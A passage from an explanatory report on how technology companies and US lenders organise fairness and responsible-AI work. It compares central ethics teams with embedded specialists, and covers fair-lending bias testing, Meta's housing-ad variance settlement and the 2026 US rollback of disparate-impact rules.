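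Prevalence also leaves out harmless posts that a moderation model limits by mistake, such as those in dialect A. A team could improve its prevalence figure by making the model stricter, which would limit more harmless posts from people whose dialect the model misclassifies. Coons asked whether Meta could break its figures down by type of violation, source or country for internal use. Meta answered that more detailed measurements would often be less accurate. This is true when samples are small, but a good fairness analyst would then look for a larger sample.

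The Responsible Innovation team might not have caught the skewed job ads that the Dutch institute ruled on, either. The team existed for years while Facebook's systems delivered job ads unevenly, and its known work focused more on how features were designed than on measuring results.

### Who can hold up a release?

The companies differ most in what happens when the people who check for harm disagree with the people who want to launch. The table shows the latest arrangement for which there is good evidence, with a date if it is old.

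| Unit | Place in the company | Part in launch decisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Legal and corporate affairs (2021); a board committee follows the programme | Oversees Sensitive Uses reviews; takes part in release assessments | Active in 2026 |
| Microsoft, responsible AI champions | Product groups and other divisions | Review impact assessments | Active in 2026 |
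| Microsoft, Sociotechnical Alignment Center | Microsoft Research | Improves the tests that others use | Active in 2026 |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Cloud and AI business | Advised product teams that agreed to take part | Closed in March 2023 |
| Google, ethical AI researchers | Research department | Published research | Lost several leaders after the 2020 firing |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Central team | Advised on product features | Disbanded in 2022 |
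| Meta, integrity teams | Inside the app groups | Advise developers; many changes also need an Integrity Review | In place in February 2023 |

The two operational teams that closed, Ethics and Society and Responsible Innovation, mainly gave advice. The Office of Responsible AI, which has survived, oversees a process that products have to go through. This fits the idea that a team is safer running a required process than relying on goodwill, since a company can drop an adviser without changing how it releases products. But the office also helps Microsoft comply with the law, which may be the real reason it has lasted. Three teams are too few to tell which explanation is right.

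A team's place in the company is also only one of many influences on its work. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) used interviews and design sessions with 90 experts to identify 24 features of companies that handle this work well, from organisational foundations to the habits of individual teams. The experts thought these features depended heavily on one another. For instance, a review step is of little use if the reviewers lack training or if nobody follows up. These findings are expert opinion, and the study did not test whether companies with more of the features cause less harm.

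Coons asked Meta how it resolves conflicts between a product's main targets and its integrity targets, and who decides. Meta replied that safety and security were an important part of how it judged the overall health of its apps, but it did not name a person or group that makes the decision.

Microsoft's most senior forum is the Responsible AI Council, a quarterly meeting of vice presidents from across the business that Smith and Scott lead jointly. Smith's department was responsible for preparing for regulation. Scott, according to Montgomery, was one of two executives pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. An executive responsible for both oversight and product releases has the authority to delay a product and can weigh the full consequences of a delay. The same executive also has a strong reason to let the product go ahead, and a champion several levels down will know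 that when deciding how strongly to object.

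## Would the work be done better inside product teams?

When Microsoft and Meta closed their central teams, both said the work would continue elsewhere, closer to particular products or problems. That may have been a convenient thing to say, but there is a good argument for doing the work there. An embedded specialist belongs to a product team and reports to its manager. At the job board, this specialist could notice that the recommender ranks mechanic openings lower for women, ask the engineer at the next desk why, and start testing a different ranking the same week. Someone from a separate team would first have to find out who owns the recommender, get permission to examine it, and persuade the owner to include a fix in the next plan.

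Even with permission, outsiders may not see much. One practitioner told Ahlawat and colleagues that a product team didn't give the ethics staff test access matching what real users got, so the staff had to write scripts to collect the product's output from outside. Another said product groups sometimes kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to plan lengthy fixes.

People who build a product may also notice failures that an outsider would miss. An AI engineer in Ecuador, interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, described a recognition model that kept making mistakes with dark-skinned people because its American training data did not match the local population. The company had its own staff create and label better data. A central office in another country might have taken much longer to find the cause.

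A separate team can make other staff less careful. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes some product staff who saw fairness as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, although only the product team understood the model. The director who had never consulted his company's fairness team thought each product team's own standards and launch checks were enough.

### Targets and planning cycles

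The main objection to doing ethics work inside product teams is that those teams have other goals. Technology companies often use a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, which every team tries to raise. These companies promote people who raise it, so someone who delays a launch to check for bias may not be promoted.

Suppose that women looking for manual work make up 2 percent of the job board's users, and that a fix would raise their applications by 10 percent. If they apply about as often as everyone else, total applications would rise by 0.2 percent. A new feature that raised everyone's applications by 1 percent would contribute five times as much to the target, so a sensible manager would build the feature first. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an engineer who ran into this problem when proposing to promote local community content. The product team resisted because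 such a "little sliver of content" would not change its main figures.

Product teams' short planning cycles make this worse, because a fix that needs six months of new data never fits into one plan. The manager can postpone it at every planning meeting, each time for a good reason, without ever deciding against it. Quick patches fit the schedule better, and one practitioner guessed that product teams would choose them nine times out of ten if nobody who worked on responsible AI was involved. Before some public demonstrations, one company introduced a list of blocked words so hastily that it broke other systems.

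A company could respond by changing the targets. An ethics worker in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* was once told that getting the chief executive to make fairness a North Star metric "would have just changed everything". But a fairness target is hard to set. When ethics staff introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that leaving its AI products alone would lose it more money than slowing them down. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone.

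Embedding also leaves each team to invent its own metrics. If the job board's search team checks whether women see as many mechanic openings as men, and its email team checks whether women click as often, nobody can work out what a woman misses across search and email. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about some product teams that designed their own fixes without consulting the ethics staff, who then had to repair or rebuild those fixes. At another company, a central group supplied the same measurements to all the product teams.

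Embedded specialists may also keep some concerns to themselves. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) asked three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, to play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products, then asked them how these conversations differed from their usual ones. Rank within the team and shared ideas about what was in "scope" both affected whether people raised a concern. At the job board, a junior specialist might feel free to ask whether the recommender is accurate for women but not whether the company should use it at all. The study doesn't show that a separate team would be bolder, and one of the corporate teams was itself a group whose job was to give ethical advice on the company's products.

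### What engineers do when they are left to it

In 2019, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published an early study of how practitioners dealt with fairness, based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 people. According to the summary in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, practitioners cared most about collecting better data and about auditing systems with little demographic information, while academic research concentrated on correcting algorithms. Some of the practitioners' attempts to make a model fairer improved its fairness metrics but made the product worse to use.

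Developers have since become more aware of the subject. In a 2024 survey that Deng and colleagues review, a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than in Holstein's study, though the two samples differed. It is less clear whether awareness changes what engineers do when a deadline approaches.

The best recent evidence comes from the December 2025 study, whose researchers interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. They did not mention fairness when recruiting, to avoid attracting mainly people who already cared about it, so the sample is less biased than most in this field. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of their decisions when it competed with performance, ease of use or deadlines. Sixteen also put the product's features first, and one practitioner called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

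Only three of the 26 participants used metrics designed to measure fairness. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics instead, and 12 did little or no checking. One participant said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80 percent. But a model could meet that standard and still be wrong for most people in a smaller group. If it were right for 95 percent of the people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of users, and for only 45 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy would be 90 percent.

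Training alone may not make fairness a priority. Several participants confused fairness with accuracy, but even the interviewee with the widest range of methods, a senior data science manager in North America who used half a dozen fairness metrics and recorded results by sex, age and region, said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody framed it explicitly as a product requirement. The engineer in Ecuador said that the company did not measure fairness and that its big concern was performance. This suggests that it collected the new data because the model was failing at its basic job, and fixing that served the team's existing target. A product team may be very good at fixing this kind of unfairness and still ignore an unfair model that performs well by its usual measures.

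Some participants did better. A few would extend a deadline to deal with a fairness problem. Another delivered on time but told the supervisor or customer which problems remained, which at least let someone else decide what to do about them.

Most of the 26 worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, in fields such as telecommunications and healthcare, so the figures can't be applied directly to a large platform. But the engineers at big technology companies in Yan and colleagues' study also spent little of their time on fairness, even though their companies had fairness teams. Neither group offers much evidence that good intentions and technical knowledge are enough.

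### A team with no product of its own

Separate teams have a different problem, because they may have no product of their own. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed between February and July 2023 described a team with product managers, engineers and designers that had to go and find products to work on.

Ethics and fairness teams learned what was being built mostly through personal contacts. No rule required anyone to tell them, so their engineers and researchers got to know product staff, although this was not part of their formal jobs. One of the first people hired onto a new team relied on what they called "folk knowledge" to learn which systems the team could audit. These contacts often led to productive projects, but building them took time away from finding and fixing problems. The process was also hard to repeat. On one team's last few projects, the specialists joined at different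 stages, with different amounts of information and staff.

The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a gap usually doesn't disturb anyone else's plans, but closing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. When the researchers asked what product teams had finally decided, many interviewees knew little about it. One applied scientist's team joined a high-priority project three months before its release to help fix problems, and the message they got was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

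In another case, an ethics team negotiated some changes to a generative AI product, but not where the commercial stakes were highest. It wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw this function as an exciting selling point. After some argument, the product team kept the function but accepted more cautious settings in other parts of the product.

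An embedded specialist might have heard about that function months earlier, when the team cared less about keeping it. But the specialist would have reported to the person who wanted to sell it. Specialists inside a product team can more easily reach the people who decide, but those people have no more reason to agree with them.

### What persuaded product teams

Required launch reviews helped. At one company, the review was optional at first, and staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Senior leaders made it compulsory later, after the ethics staff had learned how to run it and product teams had got used to it. A required review gives specialists a part in the negotiation but not the final decision. The applied scientist with three months to go worked at a company that already had well-defined release procedures.

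Shared tools, such as the fairness metrics in A/B testing platforms, drew less attention because engineers came across them in their ordinary work, without a personal invitation. They also let a small team reach many products. But shared tools only cover harms that people already know how to measure, and new products often need something made for them. During elections and other urgent periods, specialists had to build checks quickly for a single system, with little time to make them reusable.

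The most effective argument was regulation. An interviewee said that one lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Where no law applied, many specialists presented fairness as a matter of product quality. One practitioner in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This is often honest, since if a platform pays some creators less because of their race, they may well lose trust in it and leave.

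Product teams also let specialists intervene more heavily during elections and public unrest, when mistakes could be very embarrassing. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for such periods, and it led to a broader project that continued afterwards.

### Why "minimum viable ethics"?

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result of this negotiation "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. They use the term because most of the work that gets done is work that a regulator might demand, that improves the product for many users, or that prevents a scandal. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix approved if the problem posed no legal risk in the near future and the fix made the product perform much worse on its other goals.

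The moderation model wrongly limits twice as many harmless posts in dialect A, but a specialist who measured that gap accurately might have no argument to give the product team except that it is unfair. US discrimination law probably doesn't cover it, speakers of the dialect may be a small share of users, and people whose posts are limited may never find out.

The arguments that work can also change the specialists' own priorities. Some interviewees complained that their teams had put so much effort into legal compliance that they had little left for explaining systems to users or giving them more control. Focusing on the average user's experience can also do harm. Executives at one platform wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make the service more entertaining. An integrity team there argued that some of this content, such as news, had social value.

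Companies can't fix everything, and it is reasonable for them to begin with legal duties and the problems that affect the most people. Some of the specialists agreed with releasing experimental products before every problem was solved, partly to learn how people would really use them. But the criticism is that companies have given their ethics teams little reason to expect a second version after the minimum viable product.

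### The personal risk of speaking up

When no procedure requires a company to act on bad news, an individual has to raise it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes Dave (a pseudonym), who started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He realised that if a serious problem came up close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would practically have to become a whistle-blower, without protection. He also thought that ethics workers were often too junior to tell teams to cancel a product.

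Several participants said this risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who may feel a stronger duty to speak because they have experienced discrimination. One woman of colour compared some of the hostility she had met at work to racist and misogynistic internet forums. She felt she had to stay diplomatic because her position did not allow her to shut it down.

Frequent reorganisations make this harder, because persuasion depends on relationships. The intern who tried to show that slowing down would save money had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations this frequent will break up the working relationships of ethics staff inside product teams as easily as those of a separate team.

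Embedding specialists in product teams could make it riskier for them to speak up, since they would have to bring bad news to the manager who writes their performance review. In a separate team, the specialist's manager at least has the same job to do, though that did not protect Dave. Required assessments may help more, because it is easier to say that a product has failed a standard check than to object to it personally. A small minority of participants worked at companies that required such an assessment at the start of development and could then send sensitive products to a committee for approval.

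### Are the teams just for show?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies exaggerate their interest in fair AI to protect their reputations. On this view, having a separate team helps a company's reputation regardless of what the team achieves.

Some evidence supports the charge. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes a survey of ten product managers at big technology firms, all of whom the researchers knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to generalize from, but a team that product managers have never heard of can't be changing many products. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed describe companies giving responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said the teams were badly understaffed and that managers assigned engineers to the main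 models first. The review also cites research on companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations.

Some of these teams did change products, though, so the charge is too simple. A team that an executive approved for the sake of the company's image may still take its job seriously. Twitter's researchers gave the company good reasons to stop using its cropping model rather than repair it. The ethics team that argued over the generative AI product won more cautious settings. At companies with required reviews, specialists got some essential fixes made before release. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports that its participants also won changes, but their success depended heavily on personal persuasion, so the results were inconsistent.

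Settling the argument would require data on how many products changed and how many people were better off as a result. Hardly anyone has measured this, partly because a prevented harm leaves no record, which also makes it hard for teams to defend their budgets. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research that links how companies organise this work to its results, a link their own interviews could not establish.

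The people who agree to interviews are also an unusual group. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, for which more than 150 professionals were contacted. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants declined to be recorded. Ahlawat and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, personal networks and referrals. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because frustrated people may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed the strictest confidentiality agreements.

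Combining many studies does not remove this problem. Of the 161 studies in the review, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from the inside, but their employer has an interest in how the field looks. One study they cite used a stronger design than most, interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought AI ethics had become more important in that time, but even this study did not measure what happened to users.

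### A central team with people in the product groups

Companies can combine the two designs. A central team sets the standards, maintains the shared tools and employs the specialists, but each specialist spends most of their time with one product group. At the job board, a specialist could sit with the people who build the recommender and attend their planning meetings, while someone outside the group decided the specialist's pay and promotion. The central team would ensure that the search and email groups measured the same thing.

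Some of the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied had moved closer to product teams by assigning each one a contact person, writing agreements about how they would work together, and setting joint targets. Participants said this led to more consistent cooperation. The joint targets probably matter most, because they give the product manager a reason to make time for the work. The study recommends adding such goals to the planning system that product teams already use. It also recommends giving ethics teams their own engineers, since a product manager will agree to a fix more readily if someone else can build it.

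The idea also has precedents in security and privacy, where companies rely partly on "champions", members of ordinary software teams who promote security or privacy among their colleagues. Microsoft's responsible AI champions belong to the divisions whose work they review, but they don't have the outside manager that a full mixed design would give them.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this design developed at LVMH, a luxury-goods group with more than 50 largely independent business units. Five of the nine authors work for the company. They propose common standards, a central group that gives advice, and local staff who decide how to apply the standards to each system. The assessment behind this proposal shows why a company needs more than a centre and some local staff. LVMH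 already had a group-wide charter of principles, and each unit had to work out its own way of following it. In 2024 the company was still developing a central method of checking whether the units did so. The researchers found that units interpreted the principles differently and that responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent.

The evidence for the mixed design is mostly indirect. LVMH is not a platform company, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues have not shown that their proposal reduces harm, and the MIT Sloan Management Review panel's preference for a mixture is only opinion. The design tries to combine embedded staff's early knowledge with a separate team's common methods and outside manager. It could fail if specialists with two bosses end up serving the one they see every day.

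A large platform could test this by comparing product groups with and without a specialist from the central team. For each group, it could count how often a product change crosses the warning threshold on a fairness metric and goes ahead anyway, a measure Ahlawat and colleagues suggest. It would have to choose the groups at random, because managers who volunteered for a specialist would probably be the ones who already took such warnings seriously.

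## What happens where the law requires fairness testing?

Lenders in the United States can't leave fairness to the managers who volunteer for it, because the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid them to discriminate. For most of the time since, they have used statistical models to decide who gets credit, so they have been testing models for bias for much longer than platform companies have. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed account of how lenders do this testing, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers.

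Every interviewee at an institution covered by these laws described a designated fair lending team that monitors the company's compliance. The study cites seven people for this and included nobody from the smaller institutions, so there may be exceptions. Unlike some of the teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, these teams did not have to look for products to work on, because their companies required models to go to them for testing.

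### Examiners who arrive without a complaint

US employment law depends mostly on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination goes to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and then either sues or lets the worker sue. This works badly when people can't see what happened to them, because a woman who never saw the mechanic ad on Facebook wouldn't know she had a reason to complain.

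Borrowers can complain and sue, but financial regulators can also send examiners to a lender's offices to look for discrimination even when nobody has complained. If the examiners find weaknesses, they can tell the lender to fix them, and the regulator can begin formal enforcement if the lender does not.

The people Black and colleagues interviewed said these examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer's company searched for fairer models mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam", and would not have reviewed its models without the legal risk. Another lawyer described a fair lending team that used news of other lenders' settlements to argue for higher standards. An outside specialist who had seen no regular bias testing in insurance thought insurers would start only if somebody made them.

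### From the inputs to a fairer model

Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk, as Twitter and Microsoft did. They look most closely at models that approve loans or set interest rates, because those models affect customers directly.

Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the model's inputs and look for proxies, which are inputs that reveal a person's group indirectly. They use both judgement and statistics, checking for example whether an input has any sensible connection with repaying a loan and how strongly it correlates with race. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists of inputs. They ban red inputs, investigate yellow ones, and accept green ones because the link to credit is clear and easy to defend.

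This review guards against disparate treatment, but a model with acceptable inputs can still produce very unequal results, so the riskiest models also go through a disparate impact test. Suppose a lender runs its model on 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants, and the model approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the black applicants. The approval rates are 60 and 42 percent, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.70. If the lender uses the four-fifths rule as its warning level, the model fails because its ratio is below 0.80.

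Lenders don't all use the same test. Some calculate the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and rated the model's fair lending risk as low if the predictions did not widen the historic gap. By that standard, the model in the example could pass with a ratio of 0.70. But the past default rates may themselves reflect unfair lending. If earlier lenders charged black borrowers more for the same loan, the higher payments could have caused some of the defaults.

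A lender whose model fails the test may keep using it if the lender can show a legitimate business need. Many lenders first look for a less discriminatory model, one that performs about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender finds one that approves 590 white and 480 black applicants, or 59 and 48 percent, which raises the ratio to 0.81. It approves 60 more black applicants and 10 fewer white applicants than the original. It is also slightly less accurate, scoring 0.49 instead of 0.50 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well a model separates people who repay from people who default.

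Whether a lender finds such a model depends on how thoroughly it searches. The most common method is to remove one input, retrain the model, put the input back and try the next. A model with 40 inputs gives 40 alternatives. This method misses cases where two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as postcode and length of commute, because the model can still use the other one. Testing every pair would take another 780 rounds of training. A few lenders train thousands of models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the original.

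### Who decides whether the loss is acceptable?

The fair lending team can recommend the second model, but it can't make the company use it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that company policy allowed an executive to decide that a fairer model was not worth the cost and to accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another institution did not think the law required it to make "unprofitable decisions".

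Fair lending staff usually have to argue with the people responsible for the model's performance before the question reaches an executive. One interviewee called these arguments "the source of half of my misery in life". Another described modellers who would reject any alternative to a model scoring 0.50, even one that scored 0.49.

A lender can't tell from the accuracy score alone what the fairer model would cost. Suppose the original model's 1,020 loans earn the lender an average of $310 each, or $316,200 in total. If the fairer model's 1,070 loans earn an average of $300, they bring in $321,000, so the fairer model makes more money despite being less accurate. If they earn an average of $290, they bring in $310,300, about 2 percent less than the original. Some lenders did forecast results in dollars, but others argued over accuracy scores.

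There was also a double standard. Models get worse with age as customers and the economy change, and one specialist said that lenders might let performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before retraining. A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is smaller, at 2 percent. Yet a lender that would accept this loss from an ageing model might refuse it when it came from a change that produced 60 more loans to black applicants.

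Regulators had never said how much performance a lender should give up for fairness, and several interviewees wanted a number. Without one, lenders decided for themselves. Some trained thousands of models, and one engineer's company had adopted a newer technique that worked far better than dropping inputs one at a time. But a former regulator knew of several companies that would accept no loss of performance. One lawyer's institution often did not run statistical tests on ordinary credit models, partly because it was unsure what it would change if a model failed.

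Much of the work therefore went into documents for the regulator. When a lender wanted to use a model with a disparate impact, its staff wrote a memo listing the inputs, the test results, any fairer alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. One engineer thought many institutions mostly wanted "a credible performance" of a search for alternatives. Even so, when a memo lists a rejected alternative, an examiner can challenge the decision to reject it.

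### The wall between builders and testers

Many lenders keep the people who build models apart from the people who test them for bias. Banks call the builders the first line of defence and the testers the second. Only the testers can see applicants' race or sex, or estimates of them.

Lenders keep data on race from the people who build their models to avoid claims of disparate treatment. If builders could see race, a plaintiff might argue that they had used it to design the model, even if they had done so to reduce a gap. Some lenders also hide the test results from the builders. An engineer explained that if a model failed, the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning how.

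In the lending example, the testers might know that the number of years an applicant has spent at one address accounts for half the gap, but the builders learn only that the model failed. They might remove job history, retrain the model and send it back, and it would fail again. The testers, in turn, have to understand a model they did not build, and explaining it to them can take a lot of time. One specialist said that the system needed two complete modelling teams.

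This separates testers from builders more than most advocates of a fairness team have in mind. The testers don't answer to the builders, so no product manager can tell them to drop a concern. But the lender loses the close contact between testers and builders that makes an embedded specialist useful. One engineer wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model. It took a very long time to get the testing side even to talk, and the engineer eventually left the company, partly because of this.

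Some lenders have begun to relax the separation between building models and testing them for fairness. At one kind of company, the same team does both, but it tests for disparate impact only after it has built the best model it can and formally closed that stage. Another lender gives its model builders a tool that estimates the racial disparity in a model's results without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions could keep adjusting the model until the disparity disappeared, which would come close to using race in the design.

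Yet the lawyers at another company with the same legal worry reached almost the opposite conclusion. They approved a search that compared many candidate models by their effect on different groups, as long as nobody used race to train the models. Black and colleagues think that lenders exaggerate the legal danger of many newer methods. A fair lending team can't easily act on that view, because its employer would bear the risk if the opinion were wrong.

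### What the examiners did not ask about

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age and national origin as well as race and sex, but an engineer said that tests of credit models mostly covered only race and sex. Lenders had little interest in the other characteristics because regulators seemed content.

Official approval also shaped how lenders measured race. Lenders generally don't have records of borrowers' race, except for mortgages. In 2014 the main consumer finance regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), published a paper indicating that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This gave lenders a practical way to test, but also a reason not to ask borrowers directly, even though asking would be more accurate. No comparable method exists for disability.

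Companies keep old testing methods for a similar reason. An engineer who proposed improvements found the fair lending staff defensive, because their official position was that the company already did everything the law required. Admitting that a better test existed might have suggested that the old one had been inadequate.

Lenders do much more routine testing than platforms, mainly because of the law. Black and colleagues studied procedures and did not measure what happened to borrowers, so it is harder to say how much discrimination the testing has prevented. Their interviewees may also have been careful about what they said. Two of the six authors work at Upturn, an organisation that campaigns on technology and justice, though the study is not especially favourable to the system it describes.

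The laws apply to companies that provide credit, but not to those that only sell credit scores. If lawmakers copied these rules for platforms, the rules would not cover a company that supplied a recommender to other businesses.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The nearest thing to fair lending supervision at a US platform company began in June 2022, when the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case at once. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, which would be disparate treatment, and that the algorithms' effects amounted to disparate impact. Meta promised to change its ad delivery, which mattered far more for a company of its size than the $115,054 penalty it paid, the maximum under the act.

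Facebook had already tried to fix its housing ads in 2019, when it removed some targeting options and introduced Special Ad Audiences, a tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta's *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment and credit advertisers* (2022) later described the tool as "an early way to address concerns". The Justice Department alleged that the tool discriminated, and Meta agreed to stop using it for housing ads. Unlike the 2019 changes, the new settlement set a target for who actually saw the ads.

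The target uses a measure called variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's views

Meta weights the eligible audience by how many ads each person has recently seen. Suppose women make up 50 percent of the weighted audience for an ad for a flat but get only 38 percent of the views. The variance is then 12 percent, because 12 percent of the views would have to move from men to women to match that audience.

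The Variance Reduction System changes who sees an ad by adjusting its bids. Whenever somebody opens Facebook, ads compete for the space, and each gets a total value equal to its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, plus a quality score. Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta predicts a 3 percent chance that a certain man will click and a 2 percent chance for a certain woman. The ad's total value is 0.35 for him and 0.25 for her. If a rival ad's total value is 0.30 for both, only the man sees the ad for the flat. Raising the bid for the woman to 13 increases its total value for her to 0.31, so she sees it too.

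The part of the system that adjusts the bids does not receive the woman's sex or race, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. It receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest overall variance, and is trained to raise or lower bids to reduce the gap. The lender's tool similarly shows builders the size of a gap but nobody's race. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race with the same surname method lenders use.

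In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed that, among ads with more than 1,000 views, variance had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of ads by sex and 81.0 percent by estimated race. Between May and August 2024, Meta achieved 95.1 percent by sex and 85.5 percent by estimated race, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Meta chose Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, with the department's consent. Guidehouse tested the calculations on artificial data and repeated them with totals that Meta supplied, but it did not run its own ads.

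For the external evaluation, researchers bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs they used to study race, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. Across all their tests, the ads run with the system reached about 10 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person.

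Meta had also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested this with an ad for a hair product that Facebook tended to show to black women. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of the views went to black users. When the ad was labelled as housing, that share fell to 43 to 44 percent, close to the researchers' estimate of black users' share of the eligible audience. When it was labelled as a job or credit ad, the share was still 55 to 60 percent. The test used a single ad shown to three audiences, but it is unusually direct evidence of the difference between a voluntary measure and one that a court can enforce.

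The enforceable version also has limits. The settlement let Meta miss the 10 percent threshold by race for 19 percent of the larger ads and did not specify which ones. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19 percent received 79 percent of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its target while leaving most views uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did. Here too, the company measured what the authorities had asked it to measure, and Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system does not account for disability, national origin, or combinations such as race and sex.

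ProPublica reported that the executive who explained the settlement for Meta was both its vice president of civil rights and its deputy general counsel. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing the bias had never been "a question of feasibility", only of will. The timing fits that view, because Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in the same year that it agreed to build the system. It could find engineers for a difficult fairness project while cutting its general ethics staff.

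Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026. If nothing has replaced it, Meta's housing ads now have no such oversight, just as its job and credit ads had none when the researchers tested them.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess some of the risks their systems create. The experience of US lenders suggests that the effect of these assessments will depend largely on how closely regulators question them. Without that scrutiny, a platform could use its assessments to explain why nothing needs to change, as lenders sometimes do in their memos.

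### The US retreat from disparate impact

The discretion that made the examiners effective also made it easy for a new administration to stop them. In a memo, the CFPB said it would no longer examine lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. According to Black and colleagues, this essentially ended its disparate impact reviews before it had changed any rule.

In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. A year later, the CFPB deleted the disparate impact test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This "effects test" dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by consumer lawyers. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes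 Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB set July 21, 2026 as the effective date and said the rule clarified what the statute requires. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

The change is limited because a regulator can't rewrite a statute. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act and state laws are also unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). A mortgage lender therefore has more reason to keep testing than a credit-card company does. A card company has more reason to keep testing if it has customers in California, Massachusetts or New Jersey, which American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists as strict states.

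On May 27, 2026, two non-profit groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule. The companies are BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to financial institutions, and SolasAI, which develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). BLDS at least has a commercial interest in lenders having to test. A legal duty creates suppliers and specialists who will defend it, and volunteers inside a platform company rarely have that support.

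Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule became final, so they could not show how lenders would respond. But their interviewees had said that examinations mattered more than lawsuits, and the federal government has withdrawn the examinations. If the interviewees were right, many lenders will test less, even though a court could still find them liable. One lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk. A lender that measures a ratio of 0.70 and keeps its model has produced evidence against itself, and there may no longer be an examiner to criticise lenders that don't test.

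Fairness teams at platform companies face a milder version of this problem. A team that has relied on legal requirements to win arguments about job and housing recommendations will find that harder while federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact. If the team has also built its measurements into launch reviews and A/B tests, the company would have to decide to remove them. Little changes for the dialect problem in the moderation model, because the law probably never required the company to fix it.

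## Should the people who look for harm answer to the company's lawyers?

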